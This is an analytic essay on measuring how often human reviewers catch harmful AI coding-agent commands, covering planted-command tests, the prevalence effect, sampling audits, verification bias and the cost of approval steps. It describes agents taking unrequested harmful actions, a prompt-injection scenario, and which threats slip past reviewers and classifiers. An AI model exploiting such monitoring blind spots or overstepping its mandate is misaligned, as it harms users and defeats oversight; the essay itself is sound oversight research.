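Planting more requests makes the measured catch rate more precise. With *n* independent requests and a catch rate of *c*, the standard error is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). If a reviewer catches 50 out of 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies within ten points of the measured one. With 1,000 planted requests, that margin shrinks to about three points. A company can therefore learn more about its reviewers' catch rate from a few hundred planted requests than from 100 million recorded approvals.

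The experimenter should also count rejections of harmless requests, to identify reviewers who reject indiscriminately. The measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of harmful requests planted and the conditions of the test.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a test of people supervising a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

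The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain such a low figure. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including nearly all of those the testers rejected.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result does not show how individual testers differ. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger, or one tester in seven may always notice it. The difference matters to a company that can choose its reviewers, but finding out which is true would require testing each person with several planted commands.

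Anthropic also does not report how many ordinary prompts the testers rejected. If they rejected 3%, as Claude Code's users do, their 13.6% rejection rate for dangerous commands was about 4.5 times as high. If they also rejected 13.6% of ordinary prompts, they could not tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

### How the catch rate changed during a session

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which researchers had until then mostly assumed. Two months earlier, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) had listed measuring a fatigue curve on real reviewers of agent actions as future work.

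However, each tester contributed one decision, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the experimenters chose when to make the swap. If they could plant a late command only in sessions that ran past 50 prompts, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, and that difference, rather than fatigue, would explain some of the decline.

Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, a difference of 36 out of the 910 they approved. The testers were already missing most of the commands at the start of the session, although they may have brought habits from earlier work.

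The results of Turan's simulation depend heavily on this starting point. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. If this reviewer checks all 125 actions in the data set, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if it checks only 64% of the actions. The extra review makes the system less safe because it uses up the reviewer's attention.

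The simulated reviewer is still 50% reliable after 50 requests, by which point Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of the planted harmful requests. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers err even when fresh. If they start by catching 17%, giving them fewer prompts can at best keep them there, unless it also changes how they read from the beginning.

### Stakes, obvious dangers and the vendor's interest

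Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers. A command that would seriously damage a developer's work might destroy only files that the vendor was going to delete anyway, and a tester who realized this could approve it without being careless. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore reflect indifference to the outcome, whereas people working on their own projects have more reason to check what they approve.

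Research on visual search suggests that incentives help only to a degree. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that distributing rewards unequally helped people find rare targets quickly and accurately, but how often a target appeared still affected performance more than the reward did.

The testers also probably did better than they would in ordinary work, because they knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Many of the harmful requests in Anthropic's incident log, such as uploading an access token to an internal computing cluster, would be harder to recognize. The post does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were or how closely they resemble what agents really do.

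Anthropic's interest in promoting auto mode is a reason for caution about this result too. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which gives some protection against miscounting but none against choosing a setting in which people do badly. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, because the real catch rate would have to be nearly four times the measured 13.6% for reviewers to stop even half of such commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so it evidently does not take the result as proof that human review is useless.

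### Tests in which harmful requests are common

Three other tests produced much higher catch rates, and in all of them at least a third of the requests were harmful or overreaching.

Yan recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in software and paid them $10 each to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action each faced seven overreaching requests. They approved 96 of these 238 requests and caught the other 142, or 59.7%.

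The average catch rate depends heavily on one action. Thirty of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but which would hardly have hurt anyone. Only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Eleven or 12 approved each of the other five actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Leaving out the phone call raises the catch rate from 59.7% to 67.6%.

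Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not authorize it, whether or not the participant minded. Some approvals may therefore have been sensible, because the participant welcomed the extra help. But in the group that set standing rules, participants were asked at run time about 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the largest set of decisions, about 409,000 from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after an error. About 34% of the commands are threats, so an average run of ten decisions contains three or four.

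The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. About 35% of players caught every one, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything. The game also shows how much the catch rate varies with the kind of danger:

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|:--|:--|--:|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole file system | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
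| Sending data out or running foreign code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed `npm run analyze` more than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and players could see in the log above the prompt that this script sent data to an outside server. They missed three such threats with familiar script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general type. A test that plants only obviously destructive requests, as Anthropic's seems to have, would not measure this weakness.

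There were enough decisions to make sampling error negligible, but the players may not be representative. They chose to play, many probably after seeing the game on the forum Hacker News, and they knew that it contained attacks. They were also suspicious of harmless commands, blocking the deletion of a folder of build output 45% of the time, although developers routinely clear such folders before rebuilding.

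Misses rose toward the end of each run, but scalex.dev notes that this could be because time was running out, and that players who finished fewer commands may have spent longer on each one. The same difference between slow and fast reviewers could have affected the late figures in Anthropic's study.

### When the prompt hides the danger

A reviewer can miss a harmful request because the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Hossain and colleagues built their test around this problem. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the violation lies in the steps that produced the file.

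Each of the 80 volunteers judged six legitimate and six violating requests. They caught 45.0% of the violating requests with the short description of the action and 75.8% with the design organized around its consequence, although they all came from the same pool and had the same task.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. People already caught 67.5% of violations with a plain log of earlier steps. Some violations remained hard to see. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 violating requests with the log and the same number with the consequence design.

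A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers were inattentive, and neither does a high approval rate. The volunteers who saw the short description may have read every word of it. Whoever runs a planted test has to check that a careful person could recognize the harmful request from the prompt alone. Otherwise, the catch rate will depend on what the prompt shows as much as on how carefully the reviewer reads it.

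The table compares the tests. For Yan, it covers only the group that decided on every action, and "harmful" means overreaching.

| Test | Harmful share of prompts | Catch rate | Harmless requests rejected |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | No figure |
| Yan | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence design | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
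| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

Reviewers did worst in the test with the fewest harmful requests. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison alone to show that rarity was the cause, but the result fits a pattern that psychologists have studied for two decades.

### The same decisions at one harmful request in 1,000

The approval rates in the study by Hossain and colleagues are unusually informative because half of the requests were harmful and half were legitimate. Volunteers approved 73.3% of requests with the short description and 55.0% with the consequence design. Harmful requests account for 15.4 of the 18.3 percentage points between the two rates. Someone who saw only these two rates would correctly guess that volunteers with the consequence design stopped more harmful requests.

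Now suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that people decide exactly as they did in the study. The approval rate with the short description is

0.999 × 91.7% + 0.001 × 55.0% ≈ 91.6%

and with the consequence design it is

0.999 × 85.8% + 0.001 × 24.2% ≈ 85.8%

The gap in approval rates is now 5.9 points, and harmful requests account for only 0.03 of those points. The rest comes from seven extra rejections among 120 legitimate requests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two designs still catch 45.0% and 75.8% of harmful requests, but a manager comparing their approval rates would now see only that one design blocks more legitimate work.

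The calculation changes the share of harmful requests but assumes that reviewers behave the same way throughout. Reviewers who see one harmful request in 1,000 would probably behave differently from those who see one in two.

### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) made it widely known. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. The targets were as visible as before, but people had become less likely to report them.

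Training does not remove the effect, which also appears in radiologists and airport security officers, who both look for very rare things. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates in practice of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

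Researchers explain the effect using signal detection theory, which divides performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Someone with a stricter criterion misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to have the largest effects, which can be a sign that journals favor striking results. Few of the experiments used targets as rare as one in 100, let alone one in 1,000.

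For an approval step, a stricter criterion means fewer rejections of every kind. The simplest version of the theory assumes that harmful and harmless requests each vary in how suspicious they look, following normal distributions with the same spread. The catch rate is then

*c* = Φ(*d*′ + Φ⁻¹(*f*))

where *d*′ is sensitivity, *f* is the harmless-request rejection rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this formula, the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues had a sensitivity of about 1.26 with the short description and 1.77 with the consequence design.

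Suppose the rarity of harmful requests made both groups more reluctant to reject requests, until they rejected only 3% of legitimate ones. If their ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones stayed the same, their catch rates would fall from 45% to about 27% and from 76% to about 46%. With one harmful request in 1,000, both groups would approve 97.0% of all requests. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how rarity can raise approval rates while lowering catch rates, and how two groups with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many harmful requests they catch.

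A stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people also answer "absent" faster and look at fewer objects before giving up when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. A reviewer who fails to notice a suspicious command needs different help from one who notices it and decides that it is probably fine.

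### Does the effect carry over to permission prompts?

Reading a command differs from searching an image. Judging whether a command is dangerous resembles classification at least as much as search, and feedback could change the result. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones become scarce.

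Developers get some feedback when they approve a command, nothing breaks, and the agent carries on. Hundreds of such outcomes could teach them that danger is rare, much as feedback does in the laboratory. When an approval does cause harm, such as a leaked password, they may not find out for months. It is therefore plausible that reviewers adopt a stricter criterion for rejecting requests, but none of the four tests of agent reviewers checked this by varying the share of harmful requests.

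Yan's study comes closest to testing whether the share of harmful requests affects how many reviewers catch, though it does so by accident. In one group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions, so participants saw ten prompts, seven of which were overreaching. This raised the harmful share from 39% to 70% with no visible improvement in detection. Participants caught 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.7% in the group that saw every action. Both shares are far higher than is likely in ordinary coding work, so the comparison is little help in predicting how reviewers perform when harmful requests are rare. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk under those conditions and recommend that future studies vary the share.

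If the effect does carry over, it weakens a common defense of human review. Defenders can rightly say that reviewers approve nearly everything because nearly everything is harmless, but the rarity of harmful requests is also a reason to expect reviewers to miss a larger share of them.

The effect would also mean that tests full of harmful requests overstate how often reviewers catch them in ordinary use. The better groups in the table caught 60% to 76%, but they saw a harmful request every two or three prompts. Anthropic's test planted one command per session, which is closer to real conditions, so its low result deserves more weight than its commercial origin might suggest.

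The rarity of dangerous commands could also explain the decline from 17% to 5%. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester may be tired, but has also learned that prompts are seldom dangerous. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could plant a dangerous command every ten prompts for some testers and a single one after 50 prompts for others. If both groups did equally badly late in the session, fatigue would be the more likely cause. If the first group stayed alert, rarity would be the more likely cause, and breaks would help less than seeing dangerous commands more often.

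### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted tests for years. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveler's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that supervisors track each person's results, and screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take further training.

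They also tested whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the original 250. They improved both when the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered throughout, and when the extra displays were grouped in a block and half contained a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

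Later experiments traced the benefit to the impression that targets were more common, not to the feedback itself. On this account, planting works by making targets less rare, and the 50 scattered targets had in fact raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%.

The benefit was mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. If the same holds for permission prompts, a company that plants only disk-wiping commands may train its reviewers to notice those but do little to help them catch leaked passwords. Players of the browser game missed leaked passwords about three times as often as obvious destruction.

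Other evidence on planting known cases is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

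Planting requests can change how reviewers behave, so a single test may overstate how well they do after it ends. Permanent planting avoids this problem because reviewers always work under test conditions, but it is a slow way to judge individuals. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, one in 100 of them planted, sees one planted request every two days. Collecting 100 decisions on planted requests would take 200 working days, and the developer's catch rate would still be uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way. A team of 20 could measure its average catch rate with the same precision in two weeks.

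Planted commands must also be harmless if someone approves them. Anthropic solved this by changing only the text on the screen, just as airport software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a bag.

### Seeded flaws at AI companies

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the method to AI companies themselves. It warns that these companies increasingly leave the review of AI agents' work to other AI systems. The researchers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety company that has tested Anthropic's auto mode classifier by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. They know of no published test of comparable scope for the human reviewers who back up such monitors.

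Pistillo and colleagues want a government-backed reporting standard under which companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their AI agents' work. Each company would report the share that neither its monitors nor its staff noticed. Companies would also plant flawed proposals from AI agents for decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, and report how many the responsible staff overrode. Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents: airport screening and the rule that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

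The main measure would cover the monitors as well as the human reviewers. Suppose a company seeds 1,000 flaws, its monitors pass 100 of them to reviewers, and the reviewers recognize 80. The reviewers have a catch rate of 80%, but the other 900 flaws never reached them. This matters because, by Pistillo and colleagues' estimate, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches human safety reviewers. A company would need to publish the reviewers' result separately to show whether flaws were missed because of the reviewers' judgment or because of what the monitors sent them.

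The proposal also acknowledges that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted flaws probably overstate how much reviewers catch in real work. Companies could reduce this bias by making the flaws resemble real failures and planting them without warning. They would still have to choose which failures to imitate, and a good score on those would be weak evidence that reviewers catch the kinds nobody thought to plant.

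## Checking what was approved in real use

A company can use its records to learn how reviewers handle agents' real requests, rather than planted ones. Independent judges label separate random samples of approved and rejected requests as harmful or harmless, and the company calculates the catch rate from the results.

### Weighting the two samples

Suppose reviewers rejected *R* requests and approved *A*. Judges find that a share *u* of the sampled rejections and a share *v* of the sampled approvals were harmful. The reviewers then stopped about *R* · *u* harmful requests and let through about *A* · *v*, so the catch rate is roughly

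*c* ≈ *R* · *u* / (*R* · *u* + *A* · *v*)

In an invented example, reviewers answer a million requests and approve 97% of them. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewers catch 60% of those. The judges don't know the last two figures, so they have to work from samples.

| | Total | Sampled | Judged harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Rejected | 30,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 600 |
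| Approved | 970,000 | 60,000 | 25 | 404 |

The weighted estimate is that 600 of 1,004 harmful requests were rejected, or 60%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20 of 45, or 44%, because the judges examined one in 30 rejections but one in 16 approvals.

This audit takes 61,000 labels, and its result still has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Fewer than 50 planted requests would give the same precision. But the audit shows how reviewers handle the dangers that the company's agents actually produce, when the reviewers aren't taking part in a test.

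### Why rare harm needs so many labels

Finding harmful requests among the approvals takes nearly all the work, because only 0.04% of approvals are harmful. If the judges checked 1,000 approvals instead of 60,000, they would have about a 66% chance of finding no harmful requests, and the formula would give a catch rate of 100%. If they found just one, the estimate would drop to 38%.

A sample with no harmful approvals still puts an upper limit on how common they are. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule for surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. If no case appears among *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − *x*)^*n* = 0.05 for the risk *x*. If 1,000 sampled approvals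 include no harmful ones, up to 0.3% of all approvals could still be harmful. That would be 2,910 missed requests, so the catch rate could be as low as 17%.

To show that reviewers catch at least half of harmful requests, an audit would need to sample 4,850 approvals and find no harmful ones. A sample of that size would contain two harmful approvals on average, so the audit would probably fail to show this, even though the reviewers catch 60%.

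By contrast, a few audits can be enough when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking how well people review research done by AI systems. It calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. For the approvals in the example, about 11,200 audits would be needed for the same chance.

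The proposal lets auditors choose some cases at random and others because automated metrics suggest that nobody reviewed them properly. The company in the example could do the same. Suppose a screening program marks 2% of approvals as risky, including 320 of the 400 harmful ones. By sampling the risky group more heavily, the judges could match the precision of 60,000 random labels with about 20,000, some 4,400 of them from that group. To correct for the uneven sampling, they would count each harmful request found in the risky group as about 4 requests and each one found elsewhere as about 61. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the same principle, weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of being audited.

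The judges still have to sample the approvals that look safe, because the screening program may have missed the same dangers as the reviewers. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a version of this for searches that select documents for later review. An auditor who labels only the selected documents cannot put an upper limit on how many relevant ones the search missed. To rule out *m* misses among *N*₀ unselected documents, the auditor has to check on the order of *N*₀/*m* of them, even if each choice takes account of earlier results. For permission prompts, the rejected requests correspond to the selected documents, and the approved requests correspond to the unselected documents that the auditor has to check.

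### Deciding what counts as harmful

When harm is rare, even careful judges can distort the estimate. If they wrongly labeled one harmless approval in 1,000 as harmful, the company would add about 970 false misses to the 400 real ones and conclude that its reviewers catch 30% of harmful cases. A more careful second check of every approval judged harmful would remove most of these errors, and in the sample of 60,000 it would cover only about 85 approvals.

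Judges also need to know what the user asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, one user's request to "Clean up the PR" did not clearly authorize a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. A judge who sees only the command could easily make the same mistake.

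The judges should apply the same standard to approvals and rejections, ideally without knowing which is which. This is difficult because only approved actions run and leave results to examine. A company might have experts analyze the rejections but assume that an approval was harmless if nobody complained. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns of the equivalent problem in medicine, where checking positive results with a better test than is used for negative ones makes a diagnostic method look more accurate than it is.

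### Harm that nobody looks for

Verification bias arises when researchers check some results more often than others. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening program. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the other patients have cancer at the same rates as biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 50 patients with normal scans have cancer, and the scan detects only 57% of all cancers.

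The corrected figure depends heavily on a few cases. It would be 87% if the biopsies had found one cancer among the 40 patients with normal scans instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also recalculated a published cervical cancer study that had reported 100% sensitivity after correction, and found that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

With permission prompts, the bias comes from counting all the harmful requests that reviewers rejected but only the approved ones that somebody later reported. In the example with a million prompts, if users report 100 of the 400 harmful approvals, the catch rate appears to be 600 out of 700, or 86%, when it is actually 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

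The same gap in the records can make a decline in review quality look like an improvement in the agents. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. If the catch rate in the example fell from 60% to 30%, the rejection records would contain 300 harmful requests instead of 600. A manager who relied on those records might conclude that the agents had become safer.

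Anthropic's set of 52 "overeager" actions, which it used to test its classifier, shows how hard it is to collect real cases without this bias. Anthropic found these actions because an employee denied them or somebody flagged them afterward, so the set could not include a dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody later noticed. Anthropic says the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it.

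Anthropic did not calculate a human catch rate from the set, and doing so would overestimate it. For instance, if employees had denied 40 of the 52 actions, they would seem to have caught 77%, but the true rate would be 26% if another 100 dangerous actions had gone unnoticed.

The selection may also make the classifier look better than it is. The classifier caught 83% of the dangers that people noticed, but it may catch a smaller share of subtler ones. With only 52 cases, chance alone could move the 83% figure by about ten percentage points either way.

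### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its flagged sessions to compare manual approval with auto mode. The sessions are from May and June 2026 and come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant an irreversible, company-wide disaster.

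Serious unrequested harm, meaning level 7 or above, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested. The comparison covers harm that occurred in people's own work, which the experiment with 1,053 paid testers could not measure.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions and leave out the harmful requests that reviewers or the classifier stopped, so neither is a catch rate. Even if both groups had faced the same harmful requests, the figures would show only that reviewers missed about 2.6 times as many as the classifier. Reviewers would then have caught 74% if the classifier caught 90%, or 48% if it caught 80%. Some of the harm in manual sessions may not have involved a reviewer's decision, because a user's allow rules could have let the action run without a prompt.

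Flagging alone could create a gap between the modes. For example, serious harm could occur in 63 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the software could flag all 63. If it flagged a total of 1,000 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions the software flagged in each mode.

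Users also chose their own mode. People who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves put the most dangerous work into the manual group. But auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, so they have more chances to do damage in each session. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

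If the model grading the sessions has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will overlook some of the harm that the classifier allowed, and auto mode will look safer than it is. People could check for this by grading a random sample of the sessions themselves, without knowing which mode each session used.

### Less time, weaker patents

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied a similar problem at the US Patent Office. Examiners there spend an average of about 19 hours on each application. They must grant the patent unless they can explain why it fails the legal requirements, so approval is the default when time runs out.

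Frakes and Wasserman used promotions to measure how examination time affects patent approvals. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. With each step up the pay scale, the patent office gives an examiner 10 to 15% fewer hours per application, so examiners at the highest grade in the study had about half as long as those at the lowest. As examination time fell by roughly half, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points.

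Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not simply receiving better applications. The rise in their approvals is therefore much more informative than the rise in Claude Code approvals from 93% to 97%, which happened while the mix of prompts was changing. It still does not show that the additional patents were bad, because examiners might have become better at recognizing valid inventions.

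The researchers therefore compared the examiners' approvals with decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, where many of the inventors had also applied. Those offices have similar requirements but spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at the highest grade were seven percentage points less likely to win approval from both offices than patents granted by examiners at the lowest grade. As examiners had less time, they also based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness, an objection that takes especially long to prepare.

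Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that the foreign offices are an imperfect benchmark. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, which could make examiners less careful for reasons unrelated to time. However, grant rates were already rising with earlier promotions, which do not formally change supervision.

A company could study permission prompts in the same way by randomly assigning reviewers different workloads and having independent judges examine samples of what each group approved. A larger share of harmful requests among the busier group's approvals would be evidence that the heavier workload had weakened review, regardless of the approval rate.

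### What existing records can prove

Companies that cannot afford a large audit may still have reports of approved actions that did damage. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out what such reports can show in the case of social media platforms. The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors work at Meta.

When a user reports a harmful post that the platform left up, and the platform agrees and removes it, that post is a confirmed miss. A platform with *T* correct removals and *C* confirmed misses found at most *T*/(*T* + *C*) of all harmful posts. In the paper's illustration, a platform removes a million posts and later confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, it found at most 87.7% of the harmful posts, which is below a target of 95%.

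This argument holds even if the people who report posts are not representative, because unreported misses could only lower the true figure. The same applies to permission prompts. If users report 100 of the 400 harmful approvals in the example, the calculated catch rate of 86% is a valid upper limit but a misleading estimate. If they report 300, the upper limit falls to 67%.

The company still has to find out how many of its rejections stopped harmful requests. If it counted all 30,000, the ceiling with 100 reports would be 99.7%, which is almost no limit. Estimating the number from a sample of rejections gives 600 and lowers the ceiling to 86%, or about 90% after allowing for sampling error. The company also has to confirm that each report concerns an action that a reviewer approved during the same period. Counting damage from a command that an allow rule let through would wrongly lower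 the ceiling. Agarwal and colleagues also allow for some mistaken confirmations. If a fifth of the 100 reports were wrong, the 86% ceiling would rise to 88%.

Such records can show that reviewers fell short of a target, but not that they met it. If there are no confirmed reports, the highest success rate consistent with the records is 100%, however many harmful requests the reviewers approved. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to distinguish a check that found no problem from one that could not have found any. They also warn that a drop in confirmed reports isn't necessarily an improvement, because a company can cause it by confirming fewer reports.

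## Calculating what an approval step is worth

A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful commands, about one in seven, may still prevent enough damage to justify the time spent reviewing. That depends on how often harmful commands appear, how much damage they would do and how much time people spend on all the other prompts.

### Paying for information

In the 1960s, Ronald Howard and other decision theorists worked out how much a person should pay for information before making a choice. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) defined the value of information as how much a person gains by changing the choice they would otherwise have made. Information that leaves the choice unchanged has no value. To decide whether to buy information, a person averages these gains over everything it might reveal and subtracts the expected cost.

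Without an approval step, an agent would carry out every request, so the reviewer's answer changes the outcome only when it is a rejection. At a 97% approval rate, the step changes three outcomes in 100, but those few changes can be worth a lot. If a reviewer rejects one request in 10,000 and that rejection prevents a $1 million loss, the step saves an average of $100 per request. A reviewer who rejects 30% of requests saves nothing if all the rejected requests were harmless and wanted.

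Raiffa and Schlaifer also showed that information is never worth more than the expected loss from acting without it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the average harmful action costs $500, the expected loss is 50 cents per request. At $100 an hour, that buys 18 seconds of a developer's time. A longer review costs more than the expected damage, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

### The break-even catch rate

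The calculation needs three quantities besides the harm share, the catch rate and the harmless-request rejection rate. *L* is the average loss from a harmful action, *k* is the cost of reviewing one prompt, and *d* is the cost of rejecting a harmless request. Compared with having no check, the value of the step per prompt is

*v* = *p* · *c* · *L* − *k* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *d*

The first term is the harm that the reviewer prevents. The second is the cost of reviewing, which every prompt incurs, and the third is the cost of holding up harmless work. Setting *v* to zero and solving for *c* gives the break-even catch rate, at which the harm prevented equals the costs:

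*c*\* = (*k* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *d*) / (*p* · *L*)

If this comes to more than 100%, no reviewer with those costs can make the step pay.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the standard cost-loss model to checking answers before release. In this model, review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss a fault would cause. An answer with a 30% chance of a fault is therefore worth reviewing if review costs 20% of that loss, but not if it costs 40%.

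In that model, review always removes the fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption in its rule for data that software has read from financial documents. Review is worthwhile if its cost plus the expected loss from the remaining errors is less than the expected loss from accepting the data unchecked. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the probability of an error falls from *p* to *p* · (1 − *c*), and the rule reduces to *p* · *c* · *L* > *k*. The value formula also includes the cost of rejecting harmless requests.

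*READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding which of an agent's tasks should go to people. When its analysis varied the assumed success rate of human review, that assumption, rather than the agents' capability, determined how much of the range of reliability targets could be met.

### A gain and a loss at the same approval rate

Suppose reviewers answer 10,000 approval requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. They catch 13.6% of the harmful requests, the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers, and reject 3% of the harmless ones. Each request takes five seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, and each rejection of a harmless request costs $1, or 36 seconds of that time. All of these figures except the catch rate are invented.

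| | Average loss of $5,000 | Average loss of $500 |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Harm prevented | $6,800 | $680 |
| Cost of reviewing | $1,389 | $1,389 |
| Cost of rejecting harmless requests | $300 | $300 |
| Net value | +$5,111 | −$1,009 |
| Break-even catch rate | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

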